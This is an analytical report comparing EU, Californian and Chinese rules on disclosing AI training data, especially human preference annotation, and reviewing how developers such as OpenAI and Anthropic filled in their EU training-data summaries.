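| Users' ratings and conversations | 2.4 | That it used them, the products they came from and the modality |
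| A preference dataset that another organisation published | 2.1 | The name and a link if the dataset is large; otherwise a general description |
| A ready-made private preference dataset from another firm | 2.2 | The modality if a rightsholder licensed it; otherwise also a name, if publicly known, or a general description |

Section 2.6 is the vaguest of the six. It is the only one without a question about modality, and providers use the same box to report annotators' judgments and scanned books. A "yes" alone would not show that people had labelled anything. The narrative should make this clear, but the template doesn't list what the narrative should cover. An entry for the landlord record might be one sentence: "We commissioned people to compare and rate our models' answers." This would put the provider on the lowest rung of the ladder of disclosure.

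No field in the template requires providers to disclose the annotation guidelines or the annotators' number, location, pay or rate of agreement. In Section 2.2, the Commission lets providers withhold the names of private datasets that are not publicly known. It would therefore be odd if Section 2.6 required them to name a confidential annotation contractor, although one could argue that its description of "data sources" should include the contractor.

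Providers have to disclose more about an AI judge than about a human one. If a model on the market had chosen between the two answers to the tenant, the provider would have to name that model, but it doesn't have to name annotator 0417's employer. The Commission required this partly to close a loophole: a provider could otherwise train one model on undisclosed data, then train a second on the first one's output and report only synthetic data. It also thought that companies would want to know if others had trained on their models' output. Neither reason applies to annotators. Even for AI feedback, providers don't have to publish the principles that the judge applied.

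A single preference record can also fit under several headings. The tenant's question may have come from a user, the two answers from a model and the choice from an annotator. A provider must report a dataset that fits several categories only under the most relevant one, with an exception for synthetic data. The provider could put the whole record under Section 2.6, but would apparently still have to answer "yes" to the question about user interactions in Section 2.4. It is less clear whether the two answers count as synthetic data, because Section 2.5 concerns the output of "another AI model" and developers often collect comparisons of answers from the model they are training or an earlier version of it.

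Providers probably must mention annotators' choices in the summary even if those choices trained only a reward model. A provider might argue that they were never training data for the general-purpose model itself, but the Commission seems to have anticipated this argument by including human-generated data from reinforcement learning among its examples.

The template's categories are a poorer fit for newer kinds of human work, such as building tasks for reinforcement learning. If the provider commissioned an engineer to write a task, it fits most naturally in Section 2.6. If the provider bought the task ready-made from a firm that owns the rights, it might belong with licensed data in Section 2.2, where the provider would disclose only the modality and the fact that such licences exist. Whether the summary describes the same engineer's work could therefore depend on the contract.

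### The 3% rule

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same modality that the provider used for training. For text, the test is

$$\frac{\text{tokens in the dataset}}{\text{tokens in all public text datasets used}} > 0.03$$

Each large dataset must exceed 3% of the total for its modality, so a provider can have at most 33 per modality. The provider measures sizes after filtering and cannot split a dataset to get below the threshold. Web pages it scraped itself do not count towards the total.

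If a provider trained a model on public text datasets totaling 4 trillion tokens, the 3% threshold would be 120 billion tokens. A public preference dataset of 100 million tokens would make up only 0.0025% of the total, so the provider would not have to name it. The provider could include it in a general description of its smaller datasets, and this description need not mention preferences.

The same dataset would exceed the threshold if the public text totalled less than about 3.3 billion tokens. This could happen when a company modifies an existing model and reports only the data it added. If it used 2 billion tokens of public text, the preference dataset would make up 5% of that text and the company would have to name it. A provider that published a separate summary for a version with new post-training might also have to name it. The rule can therefore require more disclosure for a small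 modification than for the original model, even if both used the same preference data.

A size threshold makes sense for copyright because a larger collection usually contains more people's work. But a dataset's size is a poor guide to how much it affects a model's behaviour, as OpenAI showed when it trained InstructGPT with a small amount of human data.

Naming a public preference dataset would also be little burden for the provider. NVIDIA has already published the records, suppliers and annotators' countries for HelpSteer3-Preference. If another developer trained on it, outsiders could find all this information from the dataset's name, but under the 3% rule a developer with trillions of tokens of public text can withhold the name. NVIDIA itself would describe the dataset under Section 2.6, because Section 2.1, which covers public datasets, applies only to those compiled by a third party.

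### Trade secrets and objections to the template

The Commission tried to protect trade secrets by requiring more detail about some data sources than others. Providers must name large public datasets because these are already open. Data from private sources receive more protection, and providers do not have to disclose the exact mix of their data. The Commission wanted to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models".

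The notice explains this balance for public, licensed, other private, scraped, user and synthetic data, but not for Section 2.6. The Commission may have decided that guidelines and annotators' pay were too sensitive to publish, or it may have concentrated on copyright and given annotation little thought. Trade secrets would be a reason to leave out some details about annotation, but whether they justify leaving out all of them depends on what a competitor could learn from each.

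The list of domains has limits for rightsholders. An illustrator who keeps her portfolio on a small website will not find the site in the summary if it is outside the top 10%. The Commission recommends that providers answer questions about such sites, but they can refuse. If she posts her work on a large platform, the platform's domain may well appear, but she still won't know whether the provider used her drawings. The AI Office will not check for her, and the Commission refers such disputes to mediation and the courts.

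The Commission argues that Article 53(1)(d) requires only a summary, and that a list of individual works would go beyond it. This is a reasonable reading of the recital, but it means that many rightsholders can learn from a summary only that their work might be in the data.

The template has not settled the argument over copyright. In March 2026 the European Parliament called for new rules to protect creative works from AI training (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright*, 2026). In September the Commission opened a consultation that covers the use of copyrighted material in AI (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026).

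Some civil society criticism concerns how the template works in practice. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a list of priorities prepared for the September consultation, asks for best practices and mechanisms for implementing the transparency duty and the template. It also points out that there is no agreed standard for opting out of text and data mining, and proposes a standard and an EU registry. Without a standard, two providers could describe quite different measures in the third part of the template and both claim to have respected opt-outs. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* examined 80 completed summaries and found vague and incomplete information.

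Developers can argue that a rival could use a ranked list of 200,000 domains to see which sites were worth scraping, and that compiling and updating the list takes work. The wide size bands, the narrative answers and the shorter list for small companies all reduce these burdens. For annotation, the burden is already close to zero, since a provider can comply with a sentence that gives competitors no new information.

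The Commission could change this without amending the Act, because Article 53(1)(d) leaves the form of the summary to the template. It has promised to monitor how the template works and to review it where necessary. A revised Section 2.6 could require the names of contractors, for instance, or the number of annotators and their countries. Providers would probably object that Recital 107 rules out technical detail, though this objection would be weaker against a headcount and a list of countries than against full guidelines. The Commission's own test could be a bigger obstacle, because the Commission would have to show that people need these facts to exercise a right under EU law.

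## What must regulators be told, and what do California and China require?

Besides the public summary, Article 53 of the AI Act requires most providers to keep technical documentation that regulators can request. The Act's list of what this documentation must contain doesn't mention annotation, even though officials must keep what they read confidential. A voluntary form based on the list does mention it. California requires developers to publish the types of labels in their data. China has the most specific rules, which require developers to write annotation guidelines, train annotators, check their work, and explain the guidelines to inspectors.

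### The EU's confidential documentation

Providers must draw up the documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request, according to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The AI Act's *Annex XI* sets the minimum contents. On training data, a provider must record:

- the type and provenance of the data, and how it curated them, for example by cleaning or filtering;
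- the number of data points, their scope and their main characteristics;
- how it obtained and selected the data;
- how it looked for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases.

Annotation fits most naturally under the third item, because a developer obtains preference data by having someone make the judgments, though a provider could argue that the item is about acquiring text and images. The annex also requires the provider to describe its training methods, the reasons for its key design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". If the provider used a reward model, an honest answer would have to mention the preferences behind it.

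For models with systemic risks, the annex also requires a detailed description of the measures for adapting the model, "including alignment and fine-tuning". This should cover preference data for the most advanced models. But the documentation only has to be "appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", and the annex does not specify how much a provider must write about the people involved.

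The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) refers explicitly to annotation in its *Model Documentation Form*. Companies that sign this voluntary code commit to recording the information listed in the form. One field covers how the provider obtained and selected its data, "including methods and resources used to annotate data".

The form does not define "resources". A full answer could name the annotators' employer, give the number of annotators and describe the software they used, or a provider could say only that specialist vendors compared model answers on an internal platform. The recommended length for the whole field is 300 words, which must also cover how the provider obtained data, selected them and generated any synthetic data. If all four subjects got equal space, annotation would get 75 words, enough for a supplier, a headcount and a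 list of countries, but not for the annotation guidelines.

The form was clearly written with preference data in mind. Its sample answer about the training process describes a model "post-trained on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs" (ten passes through the data) to align it with human values. The answer leaves out whose preferences these were. A provider that copied this level of detail would confirm that it had used human feedback but disclose nothing else about that feedback.

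On the form, providers give the AI Office the size of their training data to at least two significant figures. A provider with 15 trillion tokens could therefore round to the nearest trillion, and a preference dataset of 100 million tokens would be too small to show in the total.

### Who may read the EU file

Each item in the form has boxes showing whether it is meant for the AI Office, national authorities, or companies that build products on the model. The item on annotation is meant only for the AI Office and national authorities. The companies receive information on the data's type, provenance and curation methods, as Annex XII of the Act also requires (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A company in Lisbon that builds a tenant advice service on the model would therefore have no right to learn who judged the model's answers or by what standard.

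Regulators receive the file only on request. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, and it can ask only for items strictly necessary for its task at the time. National authorities must go through the AI Office. Article 78 of the Act then requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

These limits make officials unlikely to request descriptions of annotation without a specific reason, such as a complaint that a model treats speakers of one language worse than others. The AI Office could then compare the provider's description with its account of how it looked for bias, which is also in the form.

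### High-risk systems

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, address annotation more directly. Article 10 lists annotation and labelling among the data-preparation steps that a provider must manage properly. Annex IV requires the system's technical documentation to cover labelling procedures. National authorities and the certification bodies that assess some systems before sale can read this documentation. Article 74 also gives market surveillance authorities access to the training datasets themselves when they need it for their work.

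The EU has already accepted that a regulator may need to inspect labelled records for systems that make or support decisions about particular people. Its rules for these systems do not yet apply because the Digital Omnibus postponed them.

The rules also leave a gap when a high-risk system uses another provider's model. A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model to rank job applicants, for example, can document its own labelling, but the Model Documentation Form doesn't give it access to the original provider's description of how its data was annotated. A national authority could obtain that description through the AI Office, and the form lists this situation as a particular reason for a request.

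### California's twelve items

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, is the nearest American equivalent to the EU's public summary. It covers generative AI systems that are available to Californians, free or paid, and were released or substantially modified on or after 1 January 2022. Developers must post documentation about the training data on their websites, and must do so again before releasing each new system or substantial modification.

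The law counts fine-tuning as training (Davis+Gilbert, *AI Legal Updates*, 2026), so it covers preference data. It exempts systems whose only purpose is security and integrity, systems that only operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal body. Davis+Gilbert add that companies do not have to document systems they keep within their own corporate group.

California's Civil Code section 3111 lists twelve items for the "high-level summary". The answers below are invented for a dataset of records like the one about the landlord.

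| Item in the statute | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | The developer owns them. |
| 2. How they further the system's intended purpose | They teach the model which answers people prefer. |
| 3. Number of data points, as a range if the developer wishes | 100,000 to 1 million comparisons |
| 4. Types of data points | Preference choices |
| 5. Whether they include copyrighted, trademarked or patented data, or are entirely in the public domain | Some prompts may include copyrighted text. |
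| 6. Whether the developer purchased or licensed them | No, the developer commissioned them. |
| 7. Whether they include personal information | Yes, in some prompts |
| 8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information | No |
| 9. Whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified them, and why | Yes, it removed pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, to reduce noise. |
| 10. When the developer collected them, and whether collection continues | Since March 2024; continuing |
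| 11. When it first used them | June 2024 |
| 12. Whether it used synthetic data generation | Yes |

The fourth item is the only one about labels. It defines "types of data points" as "the types of labels used" for a dataset with labels, and as the data's general characteristics for a dataset without them. In the landlord record, the label is the choice of answer B, so "preference choices" is a complete answer. Read literally, the definition lets a developer say less about labelled data than about unlabelled data, because the developer doesn't have to describe the prompts or disclose that they included questions about rent.

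The word "or" in the first item also lets a developer that owns the finished records name itself as the owner and leave out Annotator 0417's employer, which is arguably a source of the data.

The ninth item could be more useful. Meta and NVIDIA both filtered their preference data in ways that the remaining records do not show. A developer that answered this item separately for its preference data would have to disclose that it had filtered the data and why. But the statute lets developers summarise all their datasets together, so a sentence about removing low-quality content from everything would probably be enough.

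None of the listed items covers the number, location or pay of annotators, the guidelines they follow, or how often they agree. The list is not exhaustive, since the statute introduces it with "including, but not limited to", but that wording is unlikely to create a duty to publish hourly wages.

The law is also unclear about how much detail the twelve items require, so developers had to decide for themselves. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) reports that the law does not define a "high-level summary" and that no official guidance explains how to disclose enough without exposing trade secrets.

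### What developers filed in California

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is under 300 words long. It refers to annotation only in a phrase about information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", which could mean example answers, comparisons, safety ratings or all three. OpenAI says it began collecting its data in 2018 and first used them in 2021, but it gives no separate dates for human feedback. Goodwin says the filing touches on all twelve items, but the filing contains nothing about types of labels.

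OpenAI is slightly more specific on a web page for a general audience, *Approach to data and AI*, than in its legal filing. On the page, it names human feedback as a kind of training data and says this feedback comes from AI trainers, red teamers (people who try to provoke bad behaviour), employees, and users whose settings allow it. Since OpenAI already publishes this list voluntarily, it could hardly argue that including it in the filing would reveal a secret.

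Anthropic's filing is longer and follows the order of the statute. It lists four types of data: text, images, human preference data, and safety and adversarial data. It also mentions "data labeling services" as a continuing source of data. This shows that outside firms supply some of Anthropic's labelled data, but the filing does not name them.

The filing has attracted sharp criticism from Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, an article in the newsletter Model Republic. Johnston ran the document through Pangram, a program for detecting AI-written text, which classified all of it as AI-generated. He also noticed that the PDF's title still contained the word "DRAFT". These details suggest haste, but a document written by an AI model can be accurate, and his comparison of the text with the statute is better evidence:

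- Anthropic gives no dates on which it first used its datasets, though the law requires them.
- For the collection period of public data, it refers readers to its system cards. Johnston checked the card for Claude Opus 4.7 and did not find the period there.
- On aggregate consumer information, it states only that the data may include some if the underlying sources do, which would be true of almost any dataset.
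- It describes the size of its data as "billions of tokens".

Johnston thinks the last figure is too low by four to six orders of magnitude. The lower end of his range is easier to defend. In Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026), the EU summary for the later Claude Opus 5, the company ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text, which is four orders of magnitude above a billion. The EU's size bands are wide, but they are still more precise than the "general ranges" California allows.

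Even so, Johnston thinks Anthropic's filing may be the best among its peers and describes those of OpenAI and xAI as similarly vague. Anthropic's filing is better than OpenAI's on human feedback because it identifies preference data as a category. Google had also published its documentation by 1 January, according to Davis+Gilbert.

PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) predicts that the first filings will set the standard for other companies. That seems likely, because smaller developers have no reason to disclose more than OpenAI did if OpenAI faces no consequences.

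### Enforcement in California

The law sets no penalties and assigns no agency to enforce it. The state's Attorney General might be able to sue under California's general Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices. But a court would first have to decide how much detail a high-level summary needs, and a developer could argue that it had been given no guidance on this. EU providers, by contrast, have a set template and face fines.

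xAI has sued to have the law struck down. A federal court refused to suspend it in March 2026, and xAI's appeal was pending in July, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide from an advocacy group that supports the law. The statute therefore remained in force while the case continued, although the uncertainty gives developers another reason to publish as little as possible.

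### China's rules for annotators

China regulates how developers carry out annotation as well as what they disclose about it. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover research or internal use. Under Article 8, a provider that uses annotation must do three things:

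- write clear, specific and feasible annotation rules, the Chinese term for guidelines;
- assess the quality of the annotation, with spot checks for accuracy;
- train its annotators and supervise their work.

When the authorities inspect a service under Article 19, its provider must explain the sources and types of its training data, its annotation rules and how its algorithms work. It must also give the inspectors any technical, data or other support they need. The inspectors must keep commercial secrets and personal information confidential. An official could therefore ask a company why its annotators should prefer the answer that warns the tenant of a serious risk, and could probably ask to see records of them applying that rule.

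If no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

It is less certain whether Article 8 of China's *Interim Measures* covers AI feedback. One English translation uses the term "manual tagging", which would exclude AI feedback, while another uses "data annotation". A 2025 national standard supports the broader reading because it defines annotation as labelling done "manually or automatically".

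The standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025) sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. It specifies much of what Article 8 leaves open. Annotators must pass an assessment before they start work, and the provider must retrain and reassess them periodically. Annotators may not review their own judgments. The annotation rules must state the objective, data format, method and quality measures.

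The standard separates functional annotation, which teaches a model to do a task, from safety annotation, which makes its answers safer. Each needs its own rules. For functional data, the provider must check a sample from every batch and redo the batch if the content is inaccurate. For safety data, at least one reviewer must approve every item. Under this standard, Ouyang and colleagues would have needed a reviewer to approve every comparison that OpenAI used for safety.

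Some general data rules also affect preference data. A provider that buys a dataset must have a contract and must obtain and review the seller's commitments about the dataset's source, quality and safety. A provider that trains on what users type should have records of their authorisation. A Chinese developer that follows the standard would therefore have documents identifying its data suppliers, though it doesn't have to publish them.

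### The 2025 standard on annotation

A second national standard deals only with annotation. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), which also took effect on 1 November 2025, covers annotation platforms, rules, personnel and verification, and describes how to assess each. Its intended users include organisations that run annotation, customers who accept the finished data, and outside assessors.

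The State Administration for Market Regulation's draft *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024) shows what the drafters had in mind, although individual requirements may have changed before the final version. It defined preference annotation explicitly, as rating or ranking several responses in order to improve a model through reinforcement learning or other methods. It also divided the work among four roles:

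| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Annotator | Labels, rates or ranks the data |
| Reviewer | Checks the results and returns poor work |
| Arbitrator | Decides when annotators disagree |
| Supervisor | Makes spot checks and looks for security risks |

Nobody could hold two of these roles in the same task. The organisation running the annotation had to record how it assessed and selected people, what the reviewers found and how the arbitrators settled disputes. For the landlord record, an inspector could have found that 0417 chose B, that a colleague chose A and that an arbitrator decided between them. Díaz and colleagues had asked dataset developers for this kind of history.

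The draft also stated that at least 30% of the annotated data for fine-tuning should concern safety. Its definition of safety goes beyond the usual one to include censoring criticism of Communist Party rule, according to its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Article 8 of the Interim Measures requires annotation rules to comply with the rest of the Measures, which oblige providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values". Chinese officials are therefore checking whether annotators follow the state's view of a good answer. A government that can read annotation guidelines could use that power to find a developer's mistakes or to impose its own opinions, depending on the standard it applies.

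The two 2025 standards are recommended, not compulsory. The basic one is meant to support the registration and testing of AI services that can influence public opinion, so a company seeking approval has a reason to follow it. But the Georgetown translators doubt whether the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese developers compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. Neither Article 8 nor the basic standard's section on annotation covers annotators' pay or working hours.

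### Other American laws and federal pre-emption

New York legislators also introduced a training-data transparency bill in 2025. Other state AI transparency laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mainly address severe risks from the most advanced models. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* says a victory for xAI could endanger laws including these two and Illinois's SB 315. It warns that new disclosure rules from Congress would probably face the same constitutional challenge.

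The federal government could also try to override state rules. In January 2026, Davis+Gilbert wrote that AB 2013 could face a federal challenge after a White House executive order on state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so pre-emption would need an act of Congress or a court ruling.

### The regimes compared

The table compares the rules with the ladder of disclosure. "Perhaps" means that a rule's wording could support a request for the information but does not clearly require its disclosure.

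| | EU public summary | EU Model Documentation Form | EU high-risk rules | California's AB 2013 | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns it | Everyone | AI Office and national authorities, on request | National authorities; certification bodies for the documentation | Everyone | Inspecting authorities |
| Use of human feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a type of label | Yes |
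| Supplier | No | Perhaps, under "resources" | Perhaps, under provenance | Not if the developer names itself as owner | Perhaps, as a source |
| Annotation guidelines | No | A summary of methods | Labelling procedures | No | Yes, an explanation |
| Annotators' number, location and pay | No | Perhaps the number, under "resources" | No | No | No specific duty |
| Aggregate statistics | Size band for all data of one kind | Total size of the data | Main characteristics of the data | Size, as a range | No specific duty |
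| Records | No | No | Yes, where the market authority needs them | No | Perhaps, as support for an inspection |
| Reward model | No | No | No specific duty | No | Perhaps, in explaining the algorithms |

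## How have developers filled in the EU summary?

For months after the duty took effect, the largest AI companies published no summaries. Researchers who searched in January 2026 found summaries from four developers and none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. By 2 December they had found 80, including at least one from each of the six. Smaller developers have received nearly all the top grades for completing the template. OpenAI's entry on data made by people is so general that readers can't tell whether anyone compared the model's answers.

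### How the researchers grade a summary

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out a method for grading completed templates. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin. Gahntz works at Mozilla, which funded the study. The lab now uses the method in an online tracker.

Each summary gets two scores. Transparency measures how clearly, completely, consistently and correctly the provider fills in the template. Usefulness measures whether readers can find the summary, understand it and act on it, for example by blocking a crawler. The two scores can differ widely. Aleph Alpha's summary for its model Kolibri-1, for example, has an A+ for transparency and a C+ for usefulness.

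The grading has four steps:

1. An evaluator answers up to 242 questions, such as whether the provider gives contact details. Each answer earns 1 point if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or unclear.
2. The evaluator multiplies the result by a weight from 1 to 25, which reflects how important the researchers think the information is.
3. The evaluator leaves out questions that do not apply. A provider that used no synthetic data loses nothing for failing to describe it.
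4. The evaluator converts the points into percentages and then into letters.

The weights strongly affect a provider's score. If a section had two questions with weights of 25 and 1, a provider that satisfied only the first would score 25/26, or 96%, while one that satisfied only the second would score 4%.

An A+ requires 95%, an A 90%, a B+ 80%, a B 75%, a C+ 60%, a C 50%, a D+ 40% and a D 25%. AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* defines a C as documentation that is "not transparent and useful" and has some major limitations.

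The letters look more exact than they are. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and they acknowledge that they had not yet tested the method with rightsholders, providers or the AI Office. One evaluator scored each of the first summaries and a second evaluator checked the scores. They recorded no disagreements, but the second evaluator had seen the first one's answers, so this is weak evidence that two people working separately would agree.

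It is also unclear how the overall score is calculated. According to the paper, it is the average of the section scores, but according to the lab's website, it is total points divided by the maximum possible. The choice of method can change a grade. For the Polish model Bielik, the eight transparency scores in the paper average about 93%, which would be an A, but the overall score given there is 88%, a B+.

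The evaluators assume an answer is correct unless something in the summary contradicts it. They cannot check whether a provider is telling the truth when it denies using customers' conversations.

The grades are of little help in judging what providers disclose about preference data. The researchers score synthetic data and "other sources", the section where human annotation usually belongs, as a single category with 28 of the 242 questions, compared with 46 for scraped data. The questions follow the template, which has no fields for the number of annotators, their pay or their guidelines, so a provider could describe its annotation in a sentence and still get an A+.

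### The first five documents

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues assessed four labelled summaries and a similar file from Microsoft.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness | Transparency on synthetic and other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) | 100% |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) | 100% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) | 100% |
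| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) | 60% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) | 8.9% |

The Swiss AI Initiative filled in every field for Apertus and marked the ones that did not apply. SpeakLeash lost points on Bielik because it referred readers to research papers for details of its public datasets. Hugging Face skipped the field for general-purpose models that had generated its synthetic data and put the answer in the next field, which covers other models. This small mistake contributed to a score of 0% for usefulness in that category.

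Microsoft's file had more serious problems. The company left out the section on user data and answered a question about data sources by stating that it follows the laws on personal information. The researchers were not sure that Microsoft meant the file to be its public summary, because the company had not labeled it as one.

These results show that developers much smaller than OpenAI can complete the template well, but some of them had less to explain. Bria trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little information, and the Swiss AI Initiative reported no licensed, crawled, user or synthetic data for Apertus. Their high scores are therefore weaker evidence of how easily a company that uses every kind of source could do the same.

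The researchers offered to discuss the results with all four developers who had published a labelled summary. Only the Apertus team replied before the paper was finished, and it promised to take the comments into account. Its summary for Apertus v1.5 nevertheless got a B+ for transparency, slightly below the A for the original.

### From four summaries to 80

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, published by Tech Policy Press in March 2026, reported that leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI had not yet published summaries. Some companies had instead published a paragraph or two on training data with their other documentation. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, mentions data that Google obtains "directly from its workforce". This could include comparisons of answers or many other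 kinds of data.

Maynard maintains a dataset of the summaries and by July had collected them for 11 models, including ones from Google, Meta and OpenAI (*What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*). Anthropic and Mistral had still not used the template. Maynard thinks most of the gaps came from the law's later deadline for older models. That does not explain why Anthropic had no summary for Claude Fable 5, its flagship model at the time, which was too new for the later deadline.

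Enforcement seems to have had more effect. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the AI Office could start imposing fines. On 7 August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that many more providers had published summaries. The lab had found 39 summaries but had assessed 38 of them, despite the title.

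On 2 December, AIAL listed 80 summaries, of which it had graded 64, and 46 models whose summaries it judged to be missing. Both numbers had doubled since August, and the share of listed models with a summary had fallen from 66% to 63%.

These percentages are only a rough guide to compliance, partly because the lab counts models rather than companies. Microsoft accounts for 20 of the 80 summaries, including some for old models, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, whose summaries were not due until August 2027. Google accounts for 14 of the 46 missing summaries and Anthropic for six.

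The lab counts a summary as "missing" if it could not find one and believes the law requires it. The lab may be wrong in some cases. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab accepts that one document might legally cover both if Sol is based on Luna, but it plans to treat such models separately. The tracker also does not list every model, and Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are among those absent.

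Chinese developers have made the clearest progress. In August the lab found a summary from only one of them, MiniMax. By December it had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, but still listed none from Moonshot, the developer of Kimi. Maynard could not find one for Kimi K2.5 either, but points out that the duty applies only if Moonshot placed the model on the EU market.

### Grades for large and small developers

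The table gives the range of grades in the lab's tracker on 2 December.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | B+ to A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| NVIDIA | 2 | C+ to B | C+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
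| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C |

All 17 graded summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have a D+ for usefulness. The companies filled in enough of the template to score higher on transparency, but gave readers little they could act on. In its August post, the AI Accountability Lab described several reasons:

- **Finding the document.** The lab came across the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident. OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.
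- **Identifying the model.** Google published one document for a whole family of models, even though it had trained them in significantly different ways. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries within a family, and these often showed important differences.
- **Public datasets.** Most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not the version they had used. The archive changes over time, so readers could not check which pages were in the training data.
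- **Crawlers and websites.** No provider named the specific websites it had crawled. Mistral did not name its crawler either, which makes it harder for website owners to block it.
- **Hedged wording.** Microsoft wrote that it "may" use certain measures to filter illegal content. This does not tell readers whether it used them for the model in question.

The lab concluded that most providers were trying to "box-tick" their way out of their obligations. The summaries do have faults, but these don't prove that providers meant to evade the rules. A large company has more kinds of data to describe than a small developer that trained only on public datasets, and more to fear from competitors and lawsuits. Still, NVIDIA received a B for transparency on its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models, which suggests that a large company can do somewhat better than its peers.

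### OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a typical example from a leading developer. It is dated 2 September 2026, the day before OpenAI placed the model on the EU market, so OpenAI appears to have met the deadline. OpenAI ticked the highest size band for text, images, audio and video.

It also stated that the information on types and quantities of data applies to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". This may be why the tracker has no separate summary for GPT-6.2 Astra. But a provider can use one summary for several versions only if their separate summaries would be identical, and new preference data could make them differ.

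OpenAI named only one public dataset, Common Crawl, as a source of text. It also reported using public datasets of images, audio and video, but named none of them. The template's 3% rule allows this only if each of those datasets made up 3% or less of the public data of its kind. Since 33 datasets of 3% add up to only 99%, OpenAI must have used at least 34 public datasets for each of these three media, or its list is incomplete.

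In the template's section on crawled websites, developers are supposed to list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content scraped. OpenAI named no domains and gave categories instead, such as academic and patent repositories, legal and government resources, and "community and general-interest sites". The percentage in the Commission's instructions cannot be applied to a list of categories, though OpenAI could point out that the field's heading calls for a "summary" of the most relevant domain names.

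OpenAI wrote that the crawling took place from approximately March 2013 to May 2026, although the company was founded in December 2015. It did not explain the early date. Older data could have come from someone else's crawler, but OpenAI named only its own, GPTBot. In its California filing, it said it began collecting data in 2018.

OpenAI ticked "no" when asked whether it had trained GPT-6 Astra on users' interactions with the model, but "yes" for interactions with its other products, including ChatGPT and Codex. This is probably because GPT-6 Astra had no public users before its release, while people had been talking to OpenAI's earlier models in ChatGPT for years. Someone who read only the first answer might wrongly conclude that OpenAI does not train on chats.

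### What the summary leaves out about preference data

OpenAI's entry for other sources of data is 40 words long. The company wrote that it and its vendors "create data to help our models improve on a wide variety of tasks". Its only example is working with experienced professionals to create data representing "real-world knowledge work".

This could mean that accountants wrote example answers, that lawyers compared two drafts of a contract, or that engineers built problems with automatic graders. "Create data" could include choosing between two answers that a model has written, but it is an odd way to describe that. The table applies OpenAI's summary to the invented record about the landlord.

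| Part of the record | Closest information from OpenAI | What readers still do not know |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant's question | It may use conversations from products such as ChatGPT. | Whether a user, a worker or a model wrote it |
| The two answers | It used its own models to generate synthetic data. | Whether it collected pairs of answers for comparison |
| The choice of B | It and its vendors create data. | Whether a person or a model made the choice, and whether it trained a reward model |
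| Annotator 0417 | It worked with experienced professionals on some tasks. | The annotator's employer, country, pay and qualifications, and how many others did the same work |
| The guideline on serious risks | None | Everything |

OpenAI's entry falls just short of the lowest level of disclosure. OpenAI discloses that outside firms are involved, but not that people judged the model's answers.

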